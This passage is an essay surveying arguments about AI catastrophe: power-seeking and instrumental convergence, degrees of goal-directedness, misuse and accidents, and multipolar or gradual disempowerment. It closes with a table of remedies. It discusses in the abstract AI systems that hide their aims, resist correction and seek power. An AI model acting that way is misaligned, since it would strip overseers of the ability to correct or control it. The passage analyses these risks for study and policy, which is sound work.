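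The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For almost every goal, having such power is at least as good as any other position. So Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of taking control of everything than about one with many rivals of similar strength, for which trying to gain power is risky and means giving up other things it may want.

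One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together who will each accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. An AI would therefore come into conflict with humanity only if it had a use for power and its goals differed from ours in ways that matter.

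Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. He also thinks concern doesn't require precise odds, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be far too high. That reply answers someone reassured by the word "weakly", but not Thorstad, who denies that we can learn much about trained systems from random goals. Their dispute depends on what training does, and none of these theorems models the training of a neural network.

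### More and less goal-directed systems

Carlsmith's calculation treats each system as either an agentic planner or not, although he says the properties come in degrees. Grace argues that the degree could decide the outcome. The level of goal-directedness that would lead to disaster lies somewhere between that of a rock and that of a perfect utility maximiser, and nobody knows where. The pressures that push AI systems towards stronger goals also have a limited, unknown strength. An argument for risk therefore has to show that these pressures are strong enough to bring systems to the dangerous level in the time that matters, as well as that they exist.

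Buyers don't always want more goal-directedness either. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a strong optimiser often causes expensive surprises when its instructions are slightly wrong, buyers will choose a weaker one. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brain, because nothing in their design makes them search that widely for ways to raise profits.

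Grace also notes that the level of agency that suits buyers may still be too high for everyone else, because other people bear some of the harm. A company that saves money by using a more aggressive agent doesn't pay for all the harm the agent causes.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a risk estimate depends on how agentic AI systems are. Suppose half of all future systems stay within their assigned methods, 40 per cent look for new routes to an assigned goal, and 10 per cent pursue anything that would help. Suppose also that a system's chance of contributing to a catastrophe is 0, 2 and 30 per cent in these groups respectively. The average chance is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.8 per cent, and the smallest group accounts for 3 points of it. Moving half of that group into the middle one lowers the average to 2.4 per cent. Preventing the most strongly goal-directed systems may therefore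 reduce the risk much more than making all systems slightly less agentic.

Goal-directedness may not lie on a single scale. Grace suggests that a system's tendency to make itself more consistent could be separate from how consistently it judges options now. A system might pursue its present job very persistently but have no tendency to improve itself. An estimate that counts both properties as "more agentic" could overstate or understate the risk.

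### Misuse and accidents

If the agency premise were false and the most capable AI systems only ever answered questions, Carlsmith's 5 per cent risk would disappear, but the dangers he left out of it would remain. They include catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power and those in which a system fails without seeking power.

Misuse doesn't require the AI to have agency, because a person supplies the goal. A question-answering system is dangerous if it tells a terrorist how to make a disease more contagious or plans a coup for a general. Making AI more obedient doesn't reduce this risk. A system that does exactly what it is told is more useful to a government that wants to watch every citizen than one that might refuse on moral grounds. The remedies for the two risks therefore conflict, since people who fear that an AI will have its own goals usually want it to follow instructions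 more faithfully.

Accidents also remain possible when AI systems don't seek power. Carlsmith expects people to contain them more easily, because such systems won't resist correction. That is a good argument about damage that builds up slowly, but it is weaker for a system that already has a great deal of power and can do the harm before anyone reacts. If a missile-warning program mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and an officer believes it, the harm can occur even though the program doesn't seek power.

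### Losing control without an agent that takes it

Humans could also lose control even if each AI system works as its owner wishes and nobody misuses it in the ordinary sense. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He focuses on processes that produce the same result whichever agents take part. If one participant drops out or changes its mind, another takes its place and the process continues.

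In Critch's main story, companies automate their management one after another, because those that don't are too slow to compete. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. In time they use up things that people need but machines don't, such as clean water and farmland, although no single company intended this. Reforming any one of them would make little difference, because its competitors would take over its business.

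The logic doesn't depend on AI having goals. Suppose two companies face the same choice about whether to keep people reviewing their systems' decisions. The numbers below are invented and give the first company's profit.

| | Rival keeps human review | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human review | 10 | 4 |
| Drop it | 12 | 6 |

Dropping the review earns each company more whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 6, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it. The result would be the same if each company had an honest AI adviser with no aims of its own that displayed this table and answered questions about it accurately. An agreement could change the result, provided someone can enforce it.

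*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs enough people to carry out orders. If AI can do more and more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after the people they used to depend on. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. The changes can also reinforce each other, since whoever has money can influence the laws that affect how it is distributed.

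People would still have votes, property and courts, and a slow process would give them time to object. They could tax the AI companies and share the proceeds. Kulveit and co-authors worry that these protections also rest on human participation, so they may weaken just when people need them. A country could pass a law against unequal ownership of AI, but it may fear falling behind a country that doesn't. The seriousness of the danger therefore depends much more on how well governments cooperate than on the psychology of any machine.

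Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about where to direct most of the effort. If developers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intend, Carlsmith would feel substantially better about the situation. He has a point, because trustworthy AI could help people notice such a trap and negotiate a way out. But both companies in the table already have trustworthy advisers and still lack a way to hold each other to a promise. More reliable AI would provide one only if people used it for that purpose.

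Calling a network of automated companies a single agent wouldn't change the practical problem much. The network would still have no single set of goals to correct and no off switch, so the remedy would have to change the terms on which the companies compete.

The assumptions in the table below can all be true at once, of different systems or even of the same one. Someone who can't tell which ones hold has a reason to take the precautions from several rows that take few resources, as under the precautionary default.

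| Assumption | Main danger | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No agency: the system answers and computes on request | People use it to do harm, or rely on it when it is wrong | Limits on access to dangerous abilities, defences such as email filters and disease surveillance, ordinary safety engineering |
| Agency in the task sense | The system pursues a large or badly worded task too single-mindedly | Narrow tasks with limits on time, money and access; human approval for steps that nobody can undo; tests of whether it stops when told to |
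| Agency in the own-goal sense | The system hides its aims, resists correction and seeks power | Research on how training forms goals, tests and monitoring for hidden aims, delaying deployment, or designs without agency such as the Scientist AI |
| Many interacting systems, whether or not any of them has goals | Competition removes people from decisions until institutions no longer depend on them | Enforceable agreements between companies and between states, legal requirements for human control, wider sharing of the income from AI |
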